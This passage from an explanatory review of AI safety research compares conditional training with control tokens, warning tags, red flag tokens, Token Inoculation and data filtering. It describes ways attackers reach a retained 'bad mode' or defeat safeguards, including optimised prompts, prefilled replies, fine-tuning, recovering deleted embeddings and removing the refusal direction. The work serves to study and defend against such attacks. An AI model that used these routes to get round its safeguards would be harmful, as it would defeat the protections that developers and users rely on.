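All these tests measured how far a prompt could override the good token. The attacker could not remove that token or replace it with the bad one.

The same search showed that conditional training protects better when it starts early. Korbak and colleagues attacked models that had received control tokens only late in training. On personal information, a model trained with control tokens throughout needed ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model given them late reached after one. Using control tokens throughout always protected better than using them for only the last 330 million of the 3.32 billion training tokens, and usually better than using them for the last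 half.

These results come from very small models tested against an attacker from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would hold up. More recent tests suggest that direct harmful requests no longer reveal differences between safety methods. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared three models with 1.7 billion parameters. One had standard pretraining followed by safety training, another was the model from Maini and colleagues, and the third had learned to write a short safety verdict after every hundred words or so and to stop if the verdict was "unsafe". All three fulfilled almost no direct harmful requests. They differed only when the researchers used software to optimise the prompt or wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves. The model that wrote verdicts resisted both attacks best.

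### Attacks through the tokens sent to the model

A provider can reserve a control token because the token has its own number in the model's vocabulary. The provider's tokenizer converts users' text into numbers, and the provider can set it up so that nothing a user types becomes the reserved number. The provider can also reject any request that contains that number and prevent the model from generating it. A user who knows the token's name therefore gains nothing by typing it, as the Token Inoculation results showed.

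Unlike this protection, the magic tokens of Si and colleagues depend on secrecy, because they consist of ordinary vocabulary items, which the provider can't reserve by number. If each of a string's eight characters is a letter or digit, there are about 218 trillion possible strings, far too many to guess by sending requests. But a single leak would let attackers use the string, and the developer would have to retrain the model to change it.

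Both kinds of token are weaker on services that give customers more control, such as letting them write the start of the model's reply or send token IDs directly. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the inoculation token out of everything a caller can send, and they regard the token as only one layer of protection. They assume an attacker who sees only the model's output tokens and their scores.

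The protection is part of the serving stack, so it does not apply when someone obtains the weights and runs the model on different software. With the Token Inoculation model, that person could recover the original accuracy on hazardous questions without further training by placing the token at the start of the reply. Lee and colleagues say that an open release would need additional defences that act on the weights.

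Refusal training doesn't offer much protection against such an attacker either. O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently undone earlier safeguards. A retained mode therefore saves little effort for someone who can fine-tune a model, and matters more for someone who can run a model but not train one.

### Deleting the token or blocking its direction

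A reader commenting on the forum post by Korbak and colleagues worried that someone might use the bad token to make the model behave badly. The reader proposed that developers delete the token from the tokenizer and the model's parameters just before release. An attacker would then have to rediscover the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

In the 2023 models, an embedding has 768 numbers, so deleting one removes about 0.0006% of the parameters. The attacker also doesn't need to recover the original embedding, since any input that puts the network into a similar state would work. Someone with the weights can search for such an input automatically, by adjusting the input instead of the weights in a process like training.

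Deleting the bad token's embedding would achieve very little for the 2023 toxicity model, even if no one could recover it. By the earlier estimates, the model's output with the bad token is only slightly more toxic than its output with no token, so an attacker could get text nearly as toxic by leaving out the good token. Deletion makes more sense when the bad token marks only the worst text, because the output with no token is then much cleaner than the output with the bad token.

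Korbak replied to the reader that a developer could go further and block the whole direction in activation space that corresponds to the bad token. Activation space is the space of the network's possible internal states. If h is the state at some layer and v is the direction, written as a vector of length one, blocking replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The new state has no component along v, so later layers get no information from that direction. Korbak added that subtracting the token's embedding might sometimes work too. These suggestions came with no test results.

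One difficulty is choosing the right direction. The embedding describes the token as it enters the network, and later layers may represent "this text is bad" along a different direction. The experiment on bad medical advice described earlier is somewhat encouraging, because removing one direction prevented most of the misaligned answers, but finding that direction required comparing the model with a second one.

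The block also has to withstand an attacker who can change the model. If it runs as a separate step in the software, the attacker can delete that step. If the developer builds it into the weights, further training may restore the behaviour by another route. The closest evidence comes from circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text produces internal states at right angles to the ones it used to produce. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking was about as good as filtering against attacks that used only prompts, but that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content quickly undid it.

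To show that deletion or blocking had made the bad mode unrecoverable, a developer would need to try to recover it in several ways:

- searching for inputs, including artificial embeddings, that have the effect of the deleted token
- changing the internal states directly at several layers
- fine-tuning on harmless text
- fine-tuning on bad text, and counting the steps until the model writes as it once did under the token
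- combining these attacks

As with any test of removal, the developer would have to compare the results with those of a model that never read the bad text. If both models took equally long to produce such text under every attack, that would be good evidence of removal. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that these tests give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour an attacker could bring out. The 2023 experiments include no such test.

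### Harmless fine-tuning and the Safety Pretraining comparison

Many people retrain a model for harmless reasons, such as improving its mathematics, but this can still weaken its safeguards. Maini and colleagues measured this effect in their 1.7-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned each safety-trained model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then sent it harmful requests from four standard collections. They report the attack success rate, the share of these requests that the model fulfilled.

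The rate was about 8% when the warning tag had been part of pretraining, and about 30% when the tag was added only in the later fine-tuning. The paper concludes that fine-tuning with a tag doesn't eliminate unsafe behaviour that a model learned in pretraining.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two models differed in more than the timing of the tag. The first was also trained on moral lessons, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and harmful text rewritten with explanations of its dangers. The second had standard pretraining without this material. The results for the other models help to separate the effects.

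| Pretraining | Method of generating text | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 38.8% |
| Standard, tag added in fine-tuning | Not specified | About 30% |
| With the other safety data | Ordinary | 23.0% |
| With the other safety data and the tag | SafeBeam | 8.3% |

SafeBeam, explained in the next section, drops candidate continuations after which the model is likely to produce the warning tag. The other safety data lowered the rate by 15.8 points without SafeBeam, and adding SafeBeam lowered it by another 14.7, so roughly half of the total improvement doesn't depend on using the tag when generating text. Isolating the benefit of tagging early would require a model pretrained with tags but without the other safety data, and Maini and colleagues report no such model.

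The 23.0% figure is more relevant to someone who holds the weights, because SafeBeam is part of the software and that person can generate text in the ordinary way without it. This is still a large increase from the 0.7% of requests that the same model fulfilled before the mathematics training. The standard model fulfilled 1.6% at that stage, so a test then would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

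This experiment measures how well the good default survives, not how hard the bad mode is to reach. Maini and colleagues didn't fine-tune these models on harmful examples or test what the models write after the warning tag.

### When the tags enter pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kind of model and safety data, with 600 billion tokens of pretraining. They introduced the tags and other safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text.

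The best time to introduce the tags depended on how the model generated text. After fine-tuning on mathematics, SafeBeam worked best when the tags had been present from the start of training. With ordinary generation, introducing them after about 20% of training gave the strongest protection. Earlier tagging therefore did not reliably give better protection against a holder of the weights who leaves SafeBeam out.

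Models that received the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were much more robust to optimised prompts when they used SafeBeam, but with ordinary generation it made no noticeable difference when the safety data was introduced.

An earlier start also means more safety data in total, which makes these results harder to interpret. Sam and colleagues answer that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter in itself. This shows that quantity can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tag from that of the rest of the safety data. They did train some models without tags, and the clearest difference was that a simple classifier could best tell safe from unsafe text from a model's internal states when the model had been trained with tags from the start. This separation helps software that monitors for bad output. It might also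 make the bad mode easier to find for someone with the weights, though they didn't test this.

Including the safety data from the start did not appear to reduce the models' ability. These models averaged 37.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for models that never received the data.

### How filtered models withstand tampering

Filtering is the natural comparison because a model that never read the hazardous text has no mode for an attacker to recover. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the longest comparable attack O'Brien and colleagues found in previous work used 3,000. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one tampering test, and lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore any hazardous knowledge.

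This protection is modest in absolute terms. The full attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little to an attacker's costs. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset covers only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

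Filtering also fails against an attacker who puts the missing information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by prompts that contained the answer. Directly changing the model's internal states was also a surprisingly effective attack, but only on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without the missing knowledge.

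O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could make use of this weakness by giving trusted customers a database of the filtered material. The database would serve much the same purpose as the token in Token Inoculation, but a stolen copy of the model wouldn't contain the knowledge.

These results don't carry over to toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text without toxic and harmful passages. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can keep out knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, but not a propensity such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm. If so, retaining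 a toxic mode helps an attacker much less than retaining hazardous knowledge does, because an attacker could elicit toxic behaviour from a filtered model anyway.

A model can recover knowledge removed from its training data if it can work it out from what remains. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented facts about which compounds cause which health effects. They counted text as harmful only if it named a compound that would produce a given injury. When they removed that text but kept ordinary descriptions of side effects, small models could still reason backwards from an injury to a compound that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, these models gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. The rate was higher, at 62.0%, when the harmful text was rewritten as warnings instead. Removing every mention of injuries brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions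 fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Adding safety verdicts to the filtered text did better, with 2.2% harmful answers and 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions. But Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the model only through the provider's service. Someone with the weights could stop the model from writing the "unsafe" verdict, just as a provider stops it from writing the bad token.

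## Using the retained mode to detect bad output

The model in *Beyond Safe Data* that writes safety verdicts has to recognise harmful text while producing it. A conditionally trained model might be able to do the same without extra training, because it has learned what kind of text follows the bad token. A provider could detect bad output by comparing how probable a text is under the two control tokens, or by reading the probability the model gives to the bad token.

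### Comparing the two modes

To make the comparison, the provider runs the text through the model twice, once after each control token, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens each time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text x is bad:

P(bad | x) = p(bad) · p(x | bad) / [ p(bad) · p(x | bad) + p(good) · p(x | good) ]

Suppose a text's log-likelihood is −40 after the bad token and −43 after the good one. The text is then e³ ≈ 20.1 times as likely after the bad token. If 1% of all text is bad, the odds that this text is bad are (0.01 / 0.99) × 20.1, or about 0.20, which is a probability of about 17%. If 5% is bad, the odds are about 1.06 and the probability is about 51%. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, so a provider needs to know how common bad text is to interpret the result.

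The threshold for the labels also matters. In the 2023 toxicity task, about 95% of sentences had the bad token. With that prior, the text in the example would have a 99.7% probability of being bad, and a text equally likely under both tokens would still have a 95% probability. These figures are correct, but "bad" here means only that a sentence isn't among the safest 5%, so a detector built from that model would be of little use for finding abuse.

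Small errors in the likelihoods can also change the answer a lot. If each log-likelihood in the example could be wrong by up to 2 nats, about 5% of its value, the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 7. With a 1% prior, the probability could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 92%. Many of these errors should cancel because the same network produces both likelihoods, but some may not.

### GeDi

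Three years before the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used this comparison to steer one language model with another. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on text labelled with a control code for the desired property or an "anti-control code" for its opposite. This small model then guided the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. For every candidate next token, the guide computes the probability that the text including it belongs to the desired class, and the combined system draws from

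p′(next) ∝ p(next | text) · P(desired | text, next)^ω

where p comes from the large model and ω, which is greater than 1, sets the strength of the steering. If the large model finds two words equally likely, but the guide gives them class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, then with ω = 2 the safer word becomes nine times as likely as the other.

The guide needs only two passes per token, one under each code, because a language model gives probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once. An ordinary classifier would have to read each candidate continuation separately, which would take tens of thousands of passes. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token with the guide and 0.060 without it. An earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the large model's internal states to satisfy a classifier, took 3.116 seconds per token.

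To reduce toxicity, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic internet comments. Human raters scored 100 samples per system from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average was 1.45 for GPT-2 alone and 1.17 or 1.13 with the guide, depending on how they trained it. Ratings for language quality didn't fall.

Comparing the two codes also removes the effects they share. With codes for positive and negative film reviews, both make a word like "cinematic" more likely, so the comparison doesn't favour it. Guide models trained on these reviews tended to write film reviews when used on their own, whatever the prompt, and between 55% and 65% of their continuations of book chapters read like reviews. When the same models only guided GPT-2, between 2% and 16% of the continuations did, and the models still controlled the tone.

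Krause and colleagues made one change to Bayes' rule, raising each likelihood to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a number learned in training. Without this change, the differences in log-likelihood add up over a long text, and the resulting probability ends up close to 0 or 1 even when each token provides little evidence. But the correction can be severe. If the text in the earlier example had 20 tokens and α were 1, the difference of 3 nats would shrink to 0.15, and the probability with a 1% prior would fall from 17% to 1.2%. Learning α allows a correction between these two extremes.

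They also added a term to the training loss that rewards correct classification, because earlier work had found that, on large datasets, models trained to generate each class are usually worse at classification than models trained to tell the classes apart. With this term, the guide became a better classifier but predicted text less well. In a test on news topics, 74% of outputs matched the requested topic with the added term and 61% without it. The loss that Korbak and colleagues used has no such term, so their models are probably worse detectors than they could have been.

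### Reading the probability of the next tag

The 2023 loss does include the labels, so the model learns to estimate, before each new segment, how likely that segment is to be bad. Reading this estimate takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes a probability for every vocabulary item at each step. The software that blocks the bad token only has to record the token's probability first. The likelihood comparison, by contrast, grades a segment after it has been written.

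The token's probability can serve as a warning only if the training loss covers the token. Lee and colleagues left their inoculation token out of the loss, so its probability is not a usable warning. A provider could still try the likelihood comparison on their model, because it learned to predict hazardous sentences after the token. A provider who trains the token and then blocks it, as Korbak and colleagues did, keeps the warning and also stops the model from switching modes on its own.

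Maini and colleagues designed their warning tag partly to help detect bad output. They inserted it at a random 5% of the positions in each harmful passage, after finding that rates of 3% and 10% gave worse results. They also included some tagged answers in the later instruction training so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly.

For a perfect learner, the tag's probability at any point would be roughly

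p(tag next | text) ≈ 0.05 · P(harmful | text)

A reading of 0.02 would therefore mean a 40% chance that the passage is harmful, although 0.02 looks small.

This calculation has a weakness, because only about 0.6% of harmful 100-token passages would have no tag in training. In use, the text normally has no tags, and a perfect learner would treat their absence as evidence that the text is safe. If the words alone made a passage 90% likely to be harmful, 100 tokens without a tag would reduce that to about 5%. A real model may be much less affected by missing tags. The problem also matters less to a provider who only ranks candidate texts of equal length, since none of them has tags.

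### Safe Beam Search

The generation method that Maini and colleagues call Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, ranks candidates in this way. It extends beam search, a standard method that develops several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. With k partial texts, each step works as follows:

1. For each partial text, take the N most probable next tokens and make N extended candidates.
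2. Update the total log-probability of each candidate.
3. Run the model one token further on each candidate and read the probability that the warning tag comes next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
5. From the remaining half, keep the k candidates with the highest total log-probability.

At the end, the software returns the most probable of the surviving texts.

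SafeBeam has no fixed standard of safety and always discards half of the candidates, even when all of them are harmless or all of them are harmful. If a prompt leads the model only towards harmful answers, SafeBeam picks among those that appear least harmful. It can produce a refusal only if the beginning of one is among the N most probable continuations. It also takes more compute than ordinary beam search, since the model has to process all k × N candidates at every step instead of only k.

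In tests before instruction training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. That difference combines the effects of several kinds of safety data. The comparison after harmless fine-tuning, where SafeBeam lowered attack success by 14.7 percentage points, better isolates the effect of the search. Some of this improvement could still come from beam search favouring highly probable text, such as a stock refusal, so the right control would be ordinary beam search without the discarding step.

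### Red flag tokens

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, add a warning token to a finished chat model. Their aim is for the model to produce the token whenever its answer is harmful or about to become so, and otherwise to behave as before. They take a harmful answer, choose a random position i in it, usually near the start, and fine-tune with a loss that has three parts:

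- **Flagging.** At each position up to i, the loss rewards the model for giving the red flag token a high probability.
- **Continuing as before.** After the flag, the loss penalises any divergence from what the original model would have written next.
- **Harmless conversations.** On ordinary prompts, the loss penalises any divergence from the original model.

The flagging part avoids the problem of missing tags. The target at each of those positions i is the flag, even though the answer contains no flag before i, so training does not teach the model to treat an unflagged answer as safe.

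Because of the second part, the model isn't taught to refuse and keeps its harmful ability. In half of the training examples, Xhonneux and colleagues also hide the request and the earlier part of the answer, so the model has to predict the rest of a harmful answer from the flag alone. This encourages the model to store information about harmfulness in the flag. It also makes the flag work partly like a bad token, so a provider would have to keep it out of users' input.

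They trained three open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and tested them on 159 harmful and 159 harmless prompts. A defence counted as successful if the model refused or if the flag's probability passed a threshold, which was 0.001 for Llama and Phi and 0.01 for Mistral. By this measure, the models resisted almost every attack in which the attacker wrote the opening of the answer or sampled up to 16 answers to the same request. Scores on general benchmarks were nearly unchanged. Because refusals count as successes, the results measure the flag together with each model's existing safety training. However, the improvement over the original models shows that the flag caught many answers that the models hadn't refused.

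The test is too small to show how often the flag would appear by mistake in real use. Even if the flag appeared on none of 159 harmless prompts, the false alarm rate could still be nearly 2%. If 1% of requests were harmful and the detector caught 95% of them, a 2% false alarm rate would make about two-thirds of all flags wrong.

Two further tests suggest that the flag is fairly robust. It worked equally well when the harmful request came after several harmless ones, in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, even though all the training conversations had a single exchange. Xhonneux and colleagues also simulated a customer who uses a provider's fine-tuning service to remove Llama's safety training with about 100 harmful examples. They had stored the red flag training as a separate adapter, and when they applied it after the attack, the model could still flag harmful answers. A version trained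 to put the flag only at the start of the answer did about as well in most of the earlier tests, but much worse in the fine-tuning test.

The flag was less reliable when the attacker could change the model's internal states. Removing the direction associated with refusal didn't disable the flag on Llama, but it defeated the defence on Mistral and Phi. Attacks that optimised artificial input embeddings also succeeded against Mistral. Xhonneux and colleagues don't claim to protect against such an attacker, who could ignore the flag and read the harmful answer.

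In a related method, *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to begin each answer with a token for either refusing or responding. The provider can adjust how often the model refuses by setting a threshold on the refusal token's probability, without retraining the model. The method also works with separate tokens for different reasons for refusing, such as unsafe requests and questions with missing information. Because the token comes only at the start, its probability reflects the request and doesn't change if the answer turns harmful halfway through. But the method needs only examples of refusals and ordinary answers, so the model doesn't have to learn from harmful ones.

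### Does recognition require exposure?

The evidence supports the claim that training a model on bad text helps it recognise such text. Supporters of keeping bad text in the training data often argue for a stronger claim, that a model can't recognise what it was never trained on.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that an automatic scorer rated as toxic. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples. They also measured how often the pretrained models wrote toxic text. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

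| Documents removed | Data kept | Identifying toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Filtering reduced the models' toxic writing about ten times as much as it reduced their ability to identify toxicity. Under the strictest filter, accuracy at identifying toxicity fell by less than one point on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest round of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers. Exposure to toxic text during training seems to matter most for identifying difficult cases.

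The strictest filter also removed nearly 40% of the data, so some of the loss may come from having less text. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic documents improved identification. But all these models were fine-tuned on labelled toxic examples before the test, so the experiment measures the added benefit of toxic text in pretraining. It can't show how a model would do if it had been trained on no toxic text at all.

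Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of 4chan text, up to 25% of the total. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it identified toxicity on ToxiGen.

They expected this result from a small experiment on artificial data. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues measured a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

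E(i) = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where each v is a direction written as a vector of length one. Features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the data included more of them. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated ideas, which would make it harder to detect or suppress separately.

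In the language models, training on some toxic text improved detection slightly. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a component of the network, to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained only on clean text, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 points for the difference. The gain was concentrated in a group of heads that became especially accurate. Since the average gain was small, the model trained only on clean text had already learned most of what these classifiers could use.

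The larger benefit was in controlling toxicity. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic by default, but their toxicity was easier to reduce by shifting the 30 most relevant attention heads away from the toxic direction. As the share of 4chan text rose, the steered models became less toxic up to a point, then more toxic again. The intervention has to be applied each time the model generates text, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the more toxic default.

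The best evidence for the strong claim seems to be the rise in attack success, from 38.8% to 43.8%, when Maini and colleagues trained a model only on their safest web text. But the test measured whether the model fulfilled harmful requests, and a model can recognise a request as harmful and still fulfil it. The rise is also only five points, and similar safety-pretrained models without SafeBeam scored 20.0% in one of their comparisons and 23.0% in another, so small differences are weak evidence.

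In the rest of that series, the rate fell to 33.6% after adding harmful text that a language model had rewritten with explanations of its dangers, to 25.1% with refusals of harmful requests, and to 20.0% with moral lessons. These additions taught the model about harmful subjects without training it to reproduce the original text. Such rewriting isn't always safe, since in the invented world of *Beyond Safe Data*, rewriting harmful text as warnings increased harmful answers. But for the models of Maini and colleagues, training on these additions worked better than training on the unaltered harmful text or leaving it out.

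Filtered models can also recognise a subject they know little about, as the medically filtered models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* did. Token filtering made small models worse at this, but the gap closed in larger models. The filtered models had more trouble with finer distinctions within medicine, which fits the pattern in the DynaHate results. A developer who only needs to know that a request concerns biology may be able to filter heavily, but telling a dangerous question from a harmless one about the same virus probably requires more detailed knowledge.

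### Knowledge and selective refusal

Lee and colleagues tested this last possibility directly. They suspected that Token Inoculation makes refusal more selective because the model learns the hazardous answers. They varied the share of hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct, from 30% to 100% in five steps, and kept the refusals and all the other data the same. They trained five models at each level with different random seeds.

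They measured selectivity as

1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 0.75, and one that refuses both equally often has a selectivity of 0. The analysis excludes one run that fell outside preset limits on refusal rates. Across the other 24 runs, models that answered hazardous questions more accurately with the token present tended to have higher selectivity (Spearman rank correlation 0.54).

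This is moderate evidence that knowledge makes refusal more selective, and it is better than a comparison of finished models that differ in many ways. However, Lee and colleagues randomised the share of correct answers in training, while the 0.54 is the correlation between selectivity and the accuracy each model ended up with. Other differences between runs can affect both selectivity and accuracy. In a version with longer written answers and 15 runs, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with the resulting accuracy but 0.52 with the assigned share of correct answers, and randomisation supports the lower figure.

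Training on wrong answers may also do more than reduce a model's knowledge. Learning false answers to questions it could already answer gives the model a contradictory signal, which might make it worse at drawing distinctions in general. Comparing it with models that had never learned the subject would help to separate ignorance from confusion. Even if the effect is entirely due to reduced knowledge, it concerns factual answers about biology and doesn't show that a model must be able to write insults to recognise them.

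### Recognising, writing and separate classifiers

A detector needs only the ratio p(x | bad) / p(x | good), whereas a model that writes bad text needs p(x | bad) itself, including the grammar, facts and style that bad text shares with good text and that cancel in the ratio. In theory, a model with two accurate modes can therefore always recognise bad text, but a model can also learn the ratio without learning to write either kind of text, as an ordinary classifier does. The two abilities also separated in practice in the results of Longpre and colleagues, where the strictest filter halved toxic writing but left most of the ability to identify it.

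Conditional training already depends on a classifier to assign the labels. Maini and colleagues scored text with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a much smaller text classifier, and used the higher of the two scores. They added 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and two other collections to the smaller model's training data. The model trained on toxic text can therefore be separate from the one users talk to.

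The labels also limit what the deployed model can learn about harmfulness. A model may average out random errors in them, but it will learn systematic ones. Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1-8B as a scorer, and it gave an article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5 because of supposed self-harm and radiation. They chose a different scorer, but a model trained on Llama's labels could have learned to put warnings on harmless articles about gadgets.

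A built-in detector still has advantages. Reading a tag's probability requires no second model and gives an estimate before the harmful text is written. Xhonneux and colleagues add that a detector inside the model should improve as the model does. For example, it should work on requests in a rare language if the model can answer them, whereas a small classifier might not. They see the built-in detector as an addition to a separate classifier, since the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

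A separate classifier is easier to replace when the definition of harm changes. An attack on the main model's internal states also doesn't affect it, whereas the attack that removed the refusal direction got past both the refusals and the flag on two of three models. The main robustness tests of Xhonneux and colleagues compare the flag with the original models, adversarial training and a flag in a fixed position, but not with a separate classifier. Maini and colleagues don't report running SafeBeam's search with the safety classifier's score in place of the tag's probability, which would be the natural test.

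A provider can also compare likelihoods without keeping a bad mode in the deployed model. In GeDi, a separate model learned to write toxic comments. It was less than a quarter of the size of the model it guided, and users never received text from it directly.

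## Is a retained bad mode a liability or an asset?

People who disagree about keeping a bad mode often have different kinds of model in mind, such as a chatbot behind a provider's software, a set of weights that anyone can download, or a tool for safety staff. Each side's argument depends on some premises that are true of one kind but not another.

### The liability argument

The reader who proposed deleting the bad token, in a comment on the forum post by Korbak and colleagues, described the two tokens as a good/evil switch that nobody should ever set to "be evil". As an argument for removing the bad mode, this worry has four premises:

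1. The trained model still has the bad mode.
2. Someone without permission can reach it.
3. Reaching it gives that person more than they could get in other ways.
4. The developer can remove it at an acceptable cost.

Conditional training retains the bad mode by design, but one objection is that the mode might be too weak to matter. The model might also be less capable after the bad token, because that token precedes faulty code in training. A developer shouldn't count on this weakness, since in Token Inoculation the model kept its accuracy when the token was present.

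The reader also suggested deliberately making the bad mode useless, for instance by turning half of the bad-labelled data into random noise. Another commenter guessed that this would harm the good mode too, since the model needs the bad text to learn from. With the 2023 toxicity threshold, the suggested change would replace about 47.5% of the training sentences with noise.

The noise wouldn't stop a patient attacker either, because they could discard each noisy sentence and generate another. If each sentence after the bad token has an even chance of being noise, they would need to generate about 20 sentences to get ten usable ones. Without discarding sentences along the way, only about one ten-sentence passage in a thousand would be free of noise.

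Access to the bad mode depends mostly on who controls the tokens. A provider can keep the bad token out of users' input, but ordinary text can trigger the same mode, as coding-style prompts did in the work of Dubiński and colleagues. A software fault could also insert the token.

Lee and colleagues say that Token Inoculation adds no hazardous knowledge and only changes the conditions under which a model uses what it already knows. If so, an attacker may gain nothing from the retained bad mode.

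But how much a retained bad mode helps an attacker depends on which model the developer would otherwise have released. The attacker gains almost nothing compared with an unfiltered model, but a great deal compared with a model that never read the hazardous documents. For toxicity, the gain is small either way, because the 2023 bad mode was probably little worse than a standard model and filtering out toxic text offers little protection against retraining.

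### Is gating easier than removal?

The difficulty of removing a bad mode is harder to judge. In a forum discussion about training a model never to write about injuries, the researcher Alex Ray conjectured that it is very hard to stop a language model from doing something it already does, and that it would be easier to train the model to do it only in certain contexts. Ray thought an experiment could probably test this.

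Ray used "not doing something" to mean putting no probability on the text in question. Strictly, no ordinary language model can meet that standard, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. A test would therefore need a threshold, such as one bad sample in a million.

Korbak and colleagues propose the related Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour. They cite findings that language models retain their training data while learning new tasks, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. They admit that this evidence isn't strong, partly because it may not apply to training that deliberately rewards forgetting.

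Lee and colleagues' comparison of several ways of treating Qwen2.5-14B comes closest to testing Ray's conjecture. The right-hand column is an average over general biology, virology and non-science questions.

| Method | Hazardous questions: correct | Harmless questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
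| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Gating was better than unlearning at both suppressing hazardous answers and preserving harmless ones. It suppressed hazardous answers less than refusal training did, but preserved far more harmless ones. Unlearning did even worse when the models wrote out their answers, because a wrong answer can still contain real procedures. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were hazardous, 38.7% of replies from the unlearned model (RMU) contained such procedures, compared with 8.5% from the gated model (Token Inoculation).

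These results support Ray's conjecture for models that have already learned the behaviour. The conjecture doesn't apply when a developer filters the data first, because there is nothing to remove later. Lee and colleagues object that filtering requires retraining whenever the definition of a hazard changes. Their own method also requires marking the text and training again after such a change, but not pretraining from scratch.

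### Dearnaley's proposal

An ambitious case for keeping bad text came from Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. Dearnaley wanted to extend the method of Korbak and colleagues from toxic text to deceit, power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy:

1. A classifier scans the pretraining text and puts opening and closing tags around sentences that show one of these behaviours.
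2. The model pretrains on the tagged text and learns to predict the tags.
3. During generation, software blocks the banned tags, but first records their probabilities as a warning that the text may be about to turn bad.

The proposal treats a language model as a simulator of the kinds of people who wrote its training text. A prompt can ask for an honest character, but honest-seeming characters in fiction often turn out to be liars, so the model may switch to the opposite of what the prompt requested. This is known as the Waluigi effect. Dearnaley argues that banning the deceit tag is more reliable than prompting for honesty, because all the lying in well-tagged text happens inside deceit tags, so a model that can't open one would never simulate a liar.

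That conclusion depends on accurate tagging. Any lies the classifier missed would stay in the untagged text, and Nutter and colleagues found that behaviour trained under a tag can appear without it. Dearnaley expects the method to work up to roughly human-level AI, but not for a superintelligent system that invents new kinds of misbehaviour. Dearnaley also thinks the method would be hard to secure against skilled jailbreaks.

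One commenter objected that a model unable to produce "bad" tokens couldn't explain why something is bad or warn anyone about a danger. The reply was that the classifier should tag deceitful statements but not statements about deceit, so the model could still report that someone else had lied.

Other commenters worried about the switch itself. One said a bug or leaked weights could create a "maximally misaligned" system. Another thought it risky to have a "simple waluigi switch", meaning a single input that reliably turns the model into its opposite, but wasn't sure how risky.

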